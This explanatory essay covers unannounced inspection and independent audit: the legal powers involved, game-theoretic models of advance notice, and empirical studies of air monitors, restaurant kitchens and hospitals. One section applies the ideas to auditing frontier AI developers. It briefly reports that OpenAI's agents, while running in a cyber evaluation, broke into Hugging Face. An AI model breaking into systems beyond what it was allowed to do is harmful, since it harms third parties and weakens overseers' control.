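# Unannounced inspection and independent audit of high-risk technology developers

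## What inspection and audit powers consist of

An inspection is an examination of a site, its records and its staff by an outside body, usually under a legal power. Governments inspect factories, mines, drug plants, banks, detention centres and nuclear sites, mainly because the people who run them know far more about the dangers than outsiders do and sometimes have reason not to disclose them. An inspectorate is the body that employs the inspectors and has the power to send them. The inspected body is the company, department or state whose site they examine. Some inspectorates must arrange a date in writing beforehand, while others may arrive without notice at any hour.

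An audit is an independent check of an organisation's claims or practices against a stated standard. Auditors of US government programmes, for instance, follow *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), issued by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. An evaluation measures something and needs no standard for comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Measuring how often a model helps with a cyberattack is an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit once somebody compares the result with a limit the company had promised to keep. Unlike an inspection, which needs no prior suspicion, an investigation starts from an event or a suspicion, such as an explosion or a complaint, and tries to establish what happened and who was responsible.

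In practice the words slide into each other. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014) has a definition of inspection wide enough to take in any check by authorised officials, including one on documents alone. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, go the other way and count inspections as a sort of audit. So the name of a visit tells you little about what the visitor can do. It is more useful to take the power apart into five components:

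- entry: may the inspectors come in?
- notice: who knows when they are coming?
- scope: what may they see, and whom may they question?
- independence: who appoints them, who pays them and who can remove them?
- consequence: what follows from a finding, or from a refusal to let them in?

### One factory, five ways to fail

In a hypothetical varnish factory, workers fill drums with a solvent whose vapour is poisonous and explosive. The law requires the extraction fans to run whenever a drum is open. The fans use a lot of electricity, so the manager switches them off on some nights, and one of the workers writes to the labour inspectorate.

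Labour inspection makes a convenient example because one treaty covers all five components. It is the ILO's *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947 (No. 81)*, from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. (It binds only the states that ratify it, and they may exempt mines and transport.)

**Entry.** Under Article 12, inspectors with proper credentials may enter any workplace liable to inspection at any hour of the day or night. If they only have reasonable cause to believe that premises are liable to inspection, they may enter by day. This right of entry is a legal power to go onto a site whether or not the inspected body agrees at the time. Some legal systems also require a court's permission. In the United States, an inspector may need an administrative warrant, which a court grants for a regulatory inspection on a lower showing than a criminal search requires.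 Without a right of entry, the guard can turn our inspector away at the gate, and the inspectorate learns about the fans only from what the factory chooses to send.

**Notice.** The same article lets her come without notice. The ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022), which are not binding, go further and say that visits should as a rule be unannounced and that states should repeal any law requiring inspectors to warn the employer or get another agency's consent first. She must also keep quiet about the complaint, since an employer who knows why she came can guess who complained. If the manager hears on Monday that she is coming on Thursday, the fans can be running when she arrives, and she will truthfully record a well-ventilated hall. This is arguably worse than being refused entry, because the inspectorate ends up with a clean report.

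How much a warning spoils depends on how long the evidence lasts. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, sets out the reasoning in its *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022. The probability of detection combines the probability of looking while evidence is still there with the probability of recognising it. In the simplest case one multiplies them:

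$$P_{\text{detect}} = P_{\text{select}} \times P_{\text{identify}}$$

If the fans are off one night in five, an inspector who visits on a random night has a 0.2 chance of finding them off. If the vapour meter works nine times in ten, the chance of detecting the problem is 0.18. If the manager is warned, the chance that the fans are off during the visit drops to about zero, and a better meter doesn't help. But if the vapour leaves a film on the roof beams that lasts for weeks, even an announced visit may find it, unless someone has wiped the beams.

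Once inside, a labour inspector may run tests, take samples, copy records and question the employer or the staff, alone or in front of witnesses. Private interviews matter because a worker who has complained is unlikely to repeat the complaint in front of a manager. The inspector can demand only those documents that the law obliges the employer to keep, so if no rule requires a log of fan hours, she cannot use this power to demand one. To protect the employer, inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential, even after they leave the service. An inspector whose scope is too narrow may see only the areas that are in good order and miss the hazard. The ILO advises inspectorates not to confine visits to certain areas or a fixed checklist, and not to set strict limits on how long a visit may last.

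**Independence.** Article 6 requires inspectors to be public officials with stable employment, independent of changes of government and of improper outside influence. Article 15 forbids them any direct or indirect interest in the businesses they supervise. The ILO interprets "interest" broadly, to include emotional and political ties as well as financial ones. Audit bodies have similar rules. GAO asks its own analysts and auditors to attest to their independence every two weeks, according to its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. If the varnish factory inspector's brother sells the company its drums, or the ministry that owns the factory can end her contract, she might enter unannounced at two in the morning, find the fan off, and still report that the ventilation is adequate.

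Inspectors can order changes by a deadline (an improvement notice) or, where danger is imminent, measures that take effect at once (a prohibition notice). The ILO holds that an appeal should not normally suspend a prohibition notice, because workers would remain exposed to the danger while the appeal was heard. Separately, the employer may face prosecution or a fine. Without these powers and penalties, an employer could ignore the inspector's findings.

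The other components also depend on consequences for noncompliance. Article 18 requires penalties for obstructing inspectors as well as for breaking the rules they enforce. Without a penalty for refusing entry, inspectors cannot enforce their right to enter. The inspectorate need not impose the consequences itself. Its published findings can prompt insurers, customers or a parliament to act, and some bodies rely almost entirely on publication.

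### From the announced visit to the resident inspector

Inspections differ in how much notice they give. Before an announced visit, the inspected body knows the date well ahead and has time to make repairs, tidy up, rehearse or hide things. A short-notice inspection gives it hours or a few days, which is enough time to find the right engineer but not to install a new ventilation system. In an unannounced inspection, it learns the date when the inspectors arrive. A resident inspector works permanently at one site, so there is no visit date to leak, and staff don't know what she will inspect next. The drawback is presumably that she becomes familiar with the people she reports on, because she spends every working day among them.

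The IAEA distinguishes more types of inspection than most inspectorates do. At plants that make nuclear fuel, it can inspect at short notice on randomly chosen dates. The operator files operating data in a "mailbox" in near real time, so the figures should already be in before anyone knows that an inspector is coming. The agency can also inspect two plants at about the same time, which stops them from lending each other material and having it counted twice. At plants handling large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, inspection may be continuous, with or without an inspector always on site.

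Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, pose a harder problem because the machines are secret. For plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, the IAEA has "limited frequency unannounced access" to the halls where the centrifuges stand, on terms that protect the technical details. This is a form of managed access, in which agreed limits protect secrets during an inspection but still let inspectors verify what they need to.

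Unannounced visits are the general rule for labour inspectors, but under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement they are a "supplementary measure" that the IAEA may use for only a portion of its routine inspections. A likely reason is that a factory owner is subject to the law of the state that sends the inspector, whereas a state accepts nuclear inspectors by agreement and can bargain over the terms.

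### Who sends the inspectors

Inspectorates differ in where they stand relative to the inspected body, and each position tends to leave a different component weak.

An independent agency is separate from the organisation it inspects and gets its powers from a statute. One example is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites. The main strength of such an agency is its separation from the inspected body, although the government still appoints its leaders and sets its budget.

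An oversight office can also sit inside the department it checks, as inspectors general do in US federal departments. Its staff know the department's records and premises, and access is rarely their main difficulty. The office's weak point is independence, because the leaders who must answer for a bad finding may also have a say over its staff and budget.

International bodies such as the IAEA get their powers from agreements with states, which can limit both inspectors' entry and the scope of their inspections. The agency notifies the state, and in routine inspections its inspectors go only to "strategic points" that the two sides have specified beforehand. To look elsewhere, the agency can seek a special inspection, but it must first consult the state and get its agreement to any extra access.

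A licensed private auditor is a firm that a public body has authorised to carry out audits, often paid for by the company under audit. It usually gets access through a contract. US company accounts are audited this way, under public oversight. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up in 2002, registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

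Governments mix these forms. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, and split each audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Across the nine cases, public bodies did more where outsiders could suffer serious harm, where the risks were uncertain, where checking was expensive and where the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues did not measure which arrangement catches more problems.

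### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Brundage and colleagues count general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and include companies that significantly extend what an existing model can do. In January 2026 they found that most outside assessment relied on public information and publicly available products. They would have auditors also examine the systems a company runs only internally, its defences against theft and the way it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. OpenAI's agents, for example, were running in a cyber evaluation, not in a product, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A developer may also keep a dangerous system for its own staff, or give selected customers a version with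 fewer guardrails, and testing the public version would reveal little about either. Developers that had let assessors see non-public material did so by contract and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, which in the terms above means notice, scope and much of consequence. Training runs are also harder to check than the fans in a varnish factory, because an inspector can't count them by walking round a data centre. At high levels of assurance, auditors therefore have to confirm that the company has left nothing important out of what it showed them, which Brundage and colleagues call the "completeness problem".

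## How advance notice changes what inspectors find

Advance notice makes an inspection less reliable, and it probably does more harm between inspections. If inspectors always give warning, the varnish factory's manager has no reason to run the fans until a warning arrives. A small model quantifies both effects.

### A model of notice

Suppose an inspected body needs $c$ hours to hide a violation and gets $n$ hours' notice. If $n$ is less than $c$, the inspector arrives while the evidence is still there and detects the violation with probability $d$, say 0.8. If $n$ exceeds $c$, the body can clean up first, and $d$ falls to, say, 0.1. It seldom falls to zero, because people in a hurry forget things.

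Some violations take longer to hide than others. The manager can start the fans in a minute, but wiping the film off the roof beams takes a day, and installing a missing extraction duct over one of the benches takes weeks. Two days' notice is therefore enough to hide the idle fans and the film, but not the missing duct. The weeks of warning that the US Food and Drug Administration has usually given foreign drug plants might be long enough to install the duct too. No amount of notice lets a company clean up a record once a copy is outside its reach, which is part of the case for sampling an AI developer's records at random.

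Now for the incentives. In any period the body gains $g$ by violating and pays a penalty $F$ if an inspector catches it. If the chance of a visit is $p$, violating brings in $g - pdF$ on average, so the body is indifferent between violating and complying when

$$p = \frac{g}{dF}$$

Above that visit rate, a developer does better by complying. With $g = 1$, $F = 20$ and $d = 0.8$, the threshold is 6.25%, or one working day in 16. If a warning lowers $d$ to 0.1, the threshold rises to 50%, so inspectors must visit eight times as often. If $d$ drops below 0.05, the developer does better by violating even if inspectors come every day.

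Hiding has a price too, in overtime and lost output. A body with something to hide will pay that price only if it is less than the penalty it expects to escape, which here is (0.8 − 0.1) × 20 = 14. Where findings carry no penalty there is nothing to escape, and a body may not bother to hide anything even with a year's notice. (This turns out to matter for one of the hospital studies below.)

The inspectorate has to watch its own costs. A visit costs it $k$, and a catch is worth $b$. If the body violates in a fraction $q$ of periods, a visit to it brings in $qdb$ on average, and visiting breaks even when

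$$q = \frac{k}{db}$$

With $k = 1$ and $b = 10$, the numbers come out like this:

| Chance that a visit detects the violation, $d$ | Visit rate above which complying pays, $p$ | Violation rate above which visiting pays, $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | visiting never pays |

Neither side can settle into a fixed habit, so both randomize at the rates in the table. If inspectors never came, the body would always violate, which would make a visit worthwhile. If they came daily, it would always comply and the visits would find nothing. At $d = 0.1$, the expected benefit of a visit only matches its cost when the body violates all the time. An inspectorate that weighs catches against costs then has no positive reason to visit, and the body can violate permanently.

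The formula for $q$ does not include the fine $F$. Doubling the fine halves the visit rate but leaves the violation rate at 12.5%, because inspectors who expect fewer violations visit less often until violations rise again.

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms control problems of the 1960s and treats it as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. An ordinary statistical test assumes that nobody has arranged the data to deceive the tester, but in an inspection game the party that produces the data knows about the test and may plan its violation to avoid detection.

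The inspector can avoid the 12.5% violation rate by moving first. von Stengel (2014) generalised a game by Dresher in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. In a later talk on such games, von Stengel explained that the inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a randomised strategy, as long as she has inspections left. With the numbers above, 1,000 working days without commitment would produce about 62 visits, 125 days of violation and 6 catches. If the inspectorate instead publicly commits to visiting on a random 7% of days, while keeping the dates secret, it makes 70 visits and a calculating body never violates.

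Commitment is hard to sustain, though, because someone in a finance ministry will notice that those 70 visits find nothing. The condition "as long as she has inspections left" also matters, because factory managers who know the yearly quota can count visits and tell when they are safe from further inspection.

### When a schedule works better than surprise

An inspectorate sometimes does better by announcing where or when it will look. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) uses police patrols as a metaphor for school exams. Suppose the numbers above apply to a road with 100 stretches. A driver gains 1 by speeding on a stretch, the fine is 20, and a patrol catches 80% of the speeders who pass it. With seven patrols in secret places, the chance of meeting one on any stretch is 7%, and drivers obey everywhere. With five, the chance is 5%, which is below the threshold,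 and they speed on all 100 stretches. If the police publish the five locations, drivers at least slow down there. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), concludes that locations should be kept secret when police are abundant or the fine is high relative to the benefit from speeding. Lazear argues by the same logic that pupils who find learning hard learn more if the teacher tells them what is on the exam.

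Police forces do something like this when they publicise sobriety checkpoints or extra patrols on a particular highway, which Eeckhout, Persico and Todd class as crackdowns. A thinly staffed labour inspectorate could likewise announce that it will spend March inspecting solvent fans. But a patrol deters drivers for as long as it stays by the road, whereas a factory visit lasts only an afternoon. The argument also holds only if partial compliance has some value. Making five stretches of road safe saves some lives, but a state needs to divert plutonium only once, so its compliance on the announced days is worth very little.

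Another reason for a schedule is that the regulator may mostly want information. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm that profits from a reputation for quality, where costly inspections inform the regulator and give the firm a reason to make an effort. In this model, fixed periodic reviews are best if information matters most, roughly because knowledge goes stale and evenly spaced inspections leave fewer long gaps. If effort matters most, inspections should be random with a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a visit tomorrow is the same no matter when the last one was.

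Many inspection plans accidentally let firms predict when they won't be inspected. If every factory gets exactly one visit a year, a manager whose factory is inspected in January can leave the ventilation fans off for the rest of the year. The 2018 draft by Varas and colleagues describes a practical compromise in which inspectors keep separate lists of recently inspected firms and all other firms, and choose firms at random from the second list. Firms can still expect a period without inspections after each visit, but this is tolerable if their standards can't collapse and recover within that period.

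The best timing for inspections also depends on the kind of work. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models a worker on a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Periodic inspections are best if the worker's effort mainly speeds up the breakthrough, and random ones are best if it mainly delays the breakdown. Most safety work, including running extraction fans, mainly delays breakdowns.

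Scheduled visits can also support honest self-reporting. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a firm that is inspected at regular intervals while it reports compliance, and a false report would bring the maximum fine. When the firm admits a problem, the inspections stop for as long as the problem lasts. Regular dates do no harm in this model because a firm out of compliance can't restore it the night before a visit. Compliance is a persistent condition, and effort changes the odds of gaining or losing it.

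Varas and colleagues likewise treat quality as something that builds up slowly. In the notice model's terms, the theoretical case for regular, predictable inspections applies mostly to violations with a long $c$, such as the missing duct, and much less to those with a short $c$, such as the fans.

### Random inspections of workplaces

All of this assumes that firms respond to inspections. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 matched workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. He and his colleagues detected no harm to the firms' sales, credit ratings, employment,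 wages or survival.

The same three researchers then studied a much larger federal programme, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran for workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. A lottery decided whether many of these sites were inspected. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, covers 13,251 establishments in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Being selected for inspection reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3% over the year of the inspection and the three years after. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the foundation calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

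OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it drew, so the effect per actual inspection was closer to 4%, or 0.8 injuries. It also inspected 24% of the workplaces it had not drawn within the following three years, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. The published paper on the programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the effect at 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. Part of the gap between 0.8 and 2.4 probably comes from the longer window and from how each estimate treats the workplaces that were inspected without being drawn. Inspections seem to reduce injuries by between a few per cent and a tenth.

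Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would prevent the most. Under the notice model, though, such targeting may have a drawback. If firms can work out the targeting rule, those at the bottom of the list learn that their $p$ is close to zero, which is also a kind of notice.

These studies compare inspection with no inspection. Neither group got scheduled visits, so the studies can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of inspection itself. Doing that requires a case in which firms knew when inspectors would come.

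### Air monitors on a published calendar

US air quality monitoring is such a case. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether counties keep fine particles in the air below a legal limit. Many of its monitors use filters that somebody has to collect and take to a laboratory, so the agency lets some sites sample only every sixth day. It published each year's sampling calendar in advance. A county that fails the standard faces tighter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money, so $F$ is large, and $c$ is small for anyone who can cut emissions for a day.

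In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) measured pollution on both monitored and unmonitored days of the six-day cycle, using a NASA satellite that passed over every morning at about half past ten. Near 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was level across the cycle except for a dip on the monitored day.

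Weather and traffic don't run on a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation, and Zou ruled out several. He found no gap at sites with daily monitoring, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly follow the same six-day calendar but measure other hazardous pollutants, which have no legal limit. When the authorities retired a six-day monitor (he had 490 such cases), the gap closed because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days. People had apparently been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than shifting it to other days.

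The average gap of 1.6% combines months when somebody had a reason to cheat with months when nobody did. The gap was over 7% when the previous month's reading had exceeded the annual limit, and nearly zero when the air had recently been clean.

It is less clear who was doing it. Zou doubts that factories coordinated among themselves, because they rarely see the previous month's monitor readings. Local governments do see the readings, and they also issue "Action Day" warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Across 346 reporting areas, they were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can be only part of the explanation. Counties with a lot of wood product manufacturing were especially likely to have large gaps. That industry often runs below capacity, so it can presumably slow down for a day.

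The less frequent monitoring that created this opportunity saved little money. By the EPA's old cost figures, a site that monitors every sixth day costs about $21,000 a year and one that monitors daily costs $41,000, a difference of about $12 million a year across some 600 sites.

The EPA Office of Inspector General also reported in *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) that pollution rises when certain monitors are offline. The office warned that companies could adjust their emissions to the monitoring schedule because the EPA had posted it online (Reilly, 2025, *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*). The EPA agreed with both of the office's recommendations.

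Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) broadly supports Zou, but the details differ. It reports that soot was 9% higher on off days at sites that sample every third day, whereas Zou found a gap of under 0.3% at such sites, which he could not distinguish from zero. Soot was also about 4% higher when some daily monitors went down, even though daily monitors have no published days off. The brief also reports worse air at nearly 36% of intermittent sites when their monitors were off. That figure is meaningful only if it counts statistically significant differences, since chance alone would make about half of sites look worse on their off days.

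One possible explanation for the daily monitors is that their operators switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors tend to stop sampling on days when the county's forecast has triggered an air quality alert. At a Jersey City monitor that people already suspected, the sampling rate fell by 33% on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, Mu and colleagues found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. An inspected body that runs the instrument itself doesn't need advance notice, because it can choose when the inspection takes place.

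### Kitchens that knew when the inspector would call

The closest thing to an experiment on giving notice of ordinary inspections happened by accident in Maricopa County, Arizona. Health inspectors there normally arrive at restaurants and canteens without warning. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, the county switched to video calls for inspecting kitchens that served vulnerable people, such as those in hospitals and nursing homes. The calls had to be scheduled, so these kitchens knew the inspection date in advance for the first time. Inspectors still arrived unannounced almost everywhere else.

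*Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 619 of the video-inspected kitchens with 13,660 others between 2018 and 2022. Because a camera misses some violations, the study first looked at five that video should not hide. Kitchens had to test for these on screen, by holding a thermometer to the food or dipping a test strip in the cleaning solution. The scheduled inspections detected 53% fewer of these violations. Nearly all of the drop came with the first video call, and it disappeared when unannounced visits resumed. A cook can correct food that is too warm or sanitiser that is too weak before a scheduled call.

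The drop also weakens the incentive to comply. If a kitchen's $d$ falls by 53%, the inspectorate needs slightly more than twice as many visits to keep compliance worthwhile. Maricopa's inspectorate did not make the extra visits, and the kitchens seem to have noticed. Inspectors found 39% fewer violations of all types by video than they had before the change. On the first unannounced visits afterwards, they found 25% more than before the change. If the inspectors were as good at spotting violations as they had been in 2019, the kitchens had got worse by about a quarter while their records showed a large improvement.

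The pandemic itself could account for some of that quarter, since it presumably disrupted a nursing home's kitchen more than a burger bar's, and a comparison with other food businesses can't fully correct for that difference. The drop in the five testable violations is harder to attribute to the pandemic because it began and ended so abruptly.

Makofske had earlier studied how inspecting one restaurant can warn others nearby. In Las Vegas, an inspector often visits several restaurants in one casino or shopping mall on the same trip, so only the first is really surprised. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (2021) reports that the same restaurant got 21% more demerits and 31% more critical violations when it was inspected first than when it was inspected later. The difference came from violations that staff can fix quickly, which suggests the cause was advance warning rather than inspectors'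 tiredness. Food inspectors generally cite fewer violations as their day goes on, but a tired inspector should also miss violations that take longer to fix. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske 2018) had found a smaller effect in Los Angeles County, with 7.75% more violations in surprise inspections and 16.3% more of the most severe kind.

Word from the restaurant next door is enough to change what an inspector finds, and knowing which inspector will come can also help a restaurant. In Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010, Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that inspectors new to a restaurant tended to report 27% more violations than those who had been there before. They attributed this partly to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit and partly to restaurants learning what a particular inspector cares about. An inspectorate that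 keeps its dates secret but always sends the same person can therefore still let a business learn what that person looks for.

### Two hospital studies that seem to disagree

The evidence from hospitals looks contradictory. In the United States, surveyors from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stay for a week. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena examined in a 2017 paper whether fewer patients die in those weeks. They compared 244,787 admissions in survey weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. The patients were older people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

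Of the patients admitted during a survey week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, the researchers found a difference of 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22 points, only just excludes zero. When the researchers randomly shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times, the drop for the real dates was larger than for 99.5% of the shuffles. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted difference was 0.38 points, equal to nearly 6% of deaths there.

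Nobody knows what the staff did differently. The study found no significant change in infections with *Clostridium difficile*, in deaths after cardiac arrest or in two indices of patient safety. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Jena suggests that doctors concentrate harder when observed, and Barnett compares them with drivers who slow down when they see a police car. If that is right, attention has a $c$ of a few minutes, and even a completely unannounced survey measures a hospital whose staff are more attentive than usual, because surprise can't prevent changes that people make after the inspector arrives.

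*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) directly tested the effect of advance notice in Denmark, which the American study could not do. The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals, and 23 took part. Each hospital received a date for a meeting with its management and assumed that the survey would come two days earlier. Surveyors came at that time to 11 hospitals, but they visited the other 12, chosen at random, about three months before the meeting. They rated departments on 113 indicators and produced 16,202 usable ratings.

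Ehlers and colleagues conclude that unannounced surveys were no better than announced ones at finding problems in Danish hospitals. The unannounced surveys found non-compliance in 4.0% of ratings and the announced ones in 3.5%. After statistical modelling, the difference was 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.54). There was no clear difference on six standards critical to patient safety either.

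That conclusion is a little stronger than the numbers support. The confidence interval runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer problems under surprise inspection to 2.5 points more, and because the base rate was 3.5%, the upper end would mean about 70% more problems found. The trial does rule out the effect Ehlers and colleagues designed it to detect, a rise from 5% to 10%. It had trouble detecting smaller effects because ratings within one hospital were much more alike than expected, with a correlation of 0.11 instead of the 0.01 they had assumed. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the ratings provided only about a tenth of the independent information they had planned for.

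Maricopa's scheduled video calls cut the testable violations by half, but nothing like that happened in Denmark. One explanation from the notice model is that surprise can only help with problems that can be fixed during the notice period for an announced visit, but not before a surprise inspector reaches them. A cook can correct a fridge temperature well within the notice period, but hundreds of hospital staff may need longer than any reasonable notice to change how they follow up test results or hand over patients.

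That can't be the whole explanation, because the announced hospitals had more than three months' notice, which is long enough to rehearse a good deal. The other explanation is that they had no reason to. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed beforehand that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect accreditation, and even ordinary Danish surveys carried no formal financial or organisational consequences, so $F$ was close to zero. Danish doctors were already complaining that preparing for surveys took time away from patients, and Ehlers and colleagues suggest, but could not confirm, that some managers may have done nothing to prepare. If a hospital doesn't prepare for an announced survey, an unannounced one will find the same things.

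The result might well differ if hospitals faced real penalties. Ehlers and colleagues cite one earlier pilot of short-notice surveys, in two Australian accreditation programmes, which suggested that more organisations would fail than under the previous announced surveys. To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat the Danish design in a country where a hospital can lose its accreditation after a bad survey.

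## Legal grounds for entering without notice

An inspector's right of entry usually comes from a statute, a treaty in which a state agreed in advance to visits, or a rule that companies must accept inspection to sell in a market. These grounds differ mainly in what inspectors can do if they are refused entry. Some can return with the police, some can have the company fined, and some can only publish the refusal.

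### American inspectors and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A US statute that lets inspectors enter a business may therefore not be enough to justify entry without a warrant, which the owner can still challenge in court.

Before 1967, routine inspections mostly did not require a warrant. That year the Supreme Court decided *Camara v. Municipal Court*, in which a San Francisco tenant had refused to let a housing inspector in. It held that inspectors need a warrant when an occupant turns them away. A judge can issue one if the city has reasonable standards for choosing where to inspect, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last visit, even without believing that the particular flat breaks the housing code. *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, applied the rule to a locked commercial warehouse.

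The Court soon allowed exceptions to the warrant requirement. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents had broken the lock on a caterer's liquor store after he refused to open it. The Court accepted that Congress could allow warrantless inspections of the liquor trade, which governments had supervised for centuries. But Congress had provided only a fine for refusing entry, so the agents had no right to break the lock. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the statute did authorise agents to enter a gun dealer's storeroom, and the Court upheld the search. It reasoned that inspections deter only if they are frequent and unannounced, and that a dealer who takes a federal licence knows that inspectors will come.

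The labour inspectorate, OSHA, sought the same exemption from the warrant requirement, but the Supreme Court refused it in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). The owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business had turned away an inspector who had no warrant and no complaint to follow up. OSHA's statute covered nearly every employer in the country, and the Court would not treat all of them as closely regulated. It required a warrant, but under *Camara*'s lenient standard OSHA could get one by showing, for example, that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

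OSHA objected that requiring warrants would remove the surprise from inspections. If an inspector is refused entry and returns with a warrant two days later, the employer has had two days' notice. The Court answered that inspectors could obtain an *ex parte* warrant, which a judge issues after hearing only from the inspectorate. Since 1980, OSHA's rules have let it seek one before attempting entry, for instance when an employer has a history of refusing inspections. The manager then learns of the inspection and the warrant at the same time, and a court can hold him in contempt if he still refuses. An inspectorate that chooses sites by lottery, as OSHA did with dangerous workplaces, can also show the judge a neutral selection plan.

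Judges sometimes refuse to issue administrative warrants. Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use* describes a May 2025 case in which the court denied the government an administrative warrant for a workplace immigration raid. The court held that such a raid required the fuller showing needed for a criminal search warrant.

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed mine inspections without a warrant, an exception it had earlier denied to OSHA. The federal mine safety law requires at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, and it forbids advance notice. A quarry operator had stopped an inspector partway through an inspection and demanded a warrant. The Court ruled that none was needed because owners already knew from the law that inspectors would come regularly and what standards they would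 check. It also noted that inspectors couldn't force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to seek an order from a federal court, where the owner could object.

### From a Brooklyn junkyard to the hotels of Los Angeles

At about noon on 17 November 1982, five plainclothes police officers walked into Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his log of vehicles and parts. He had neither. They copied down serial numbers, checked them against a police computer and found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. New York law let officers make such inspections during business hours and made refusal a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the search and set out a test that courts still use. If a business belongs to a closely regulated industry, officials may inspect it without a warrant on three conditions:

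- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry
- warrantless inspections are necessary to further the regulatory scheme
- the statute does the work of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope.

The Supreme Court's treatment of junkyards as a closely regulated industry in *New York v. Burger* (1987) seems strained. LibreTexts' *Administrative Searches*, a textbook chapter, calls it somewhat implausible, and the three dissenting justices thought that most businesses in New York City would qualify by the same standard. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court declined to follow *Burger* when it interpreted the state constitution. State inspectors can therefore face a stricter rule than federal inspectors.

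In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city ordinance that let police read hotel guest registers on demand. A hotelier who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*. The Court ruled against the ordinance because it gave hoteliers no opportunity for precompliance review, which means putting the demand before a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty.

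The city also argued, as a fallback, that hotels are a closely regulated industry. The majority replied that the Court had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards), that running a hotel poses no comparable risk to the public, and that most of the rules for hotels apply to many other businesses. Even if hotels had qualified, the ordinance would have failed *Burger*'s conditions, because the police didn't need to search without a warrant and the ordinance hardly limited which hotels they searched or how often.

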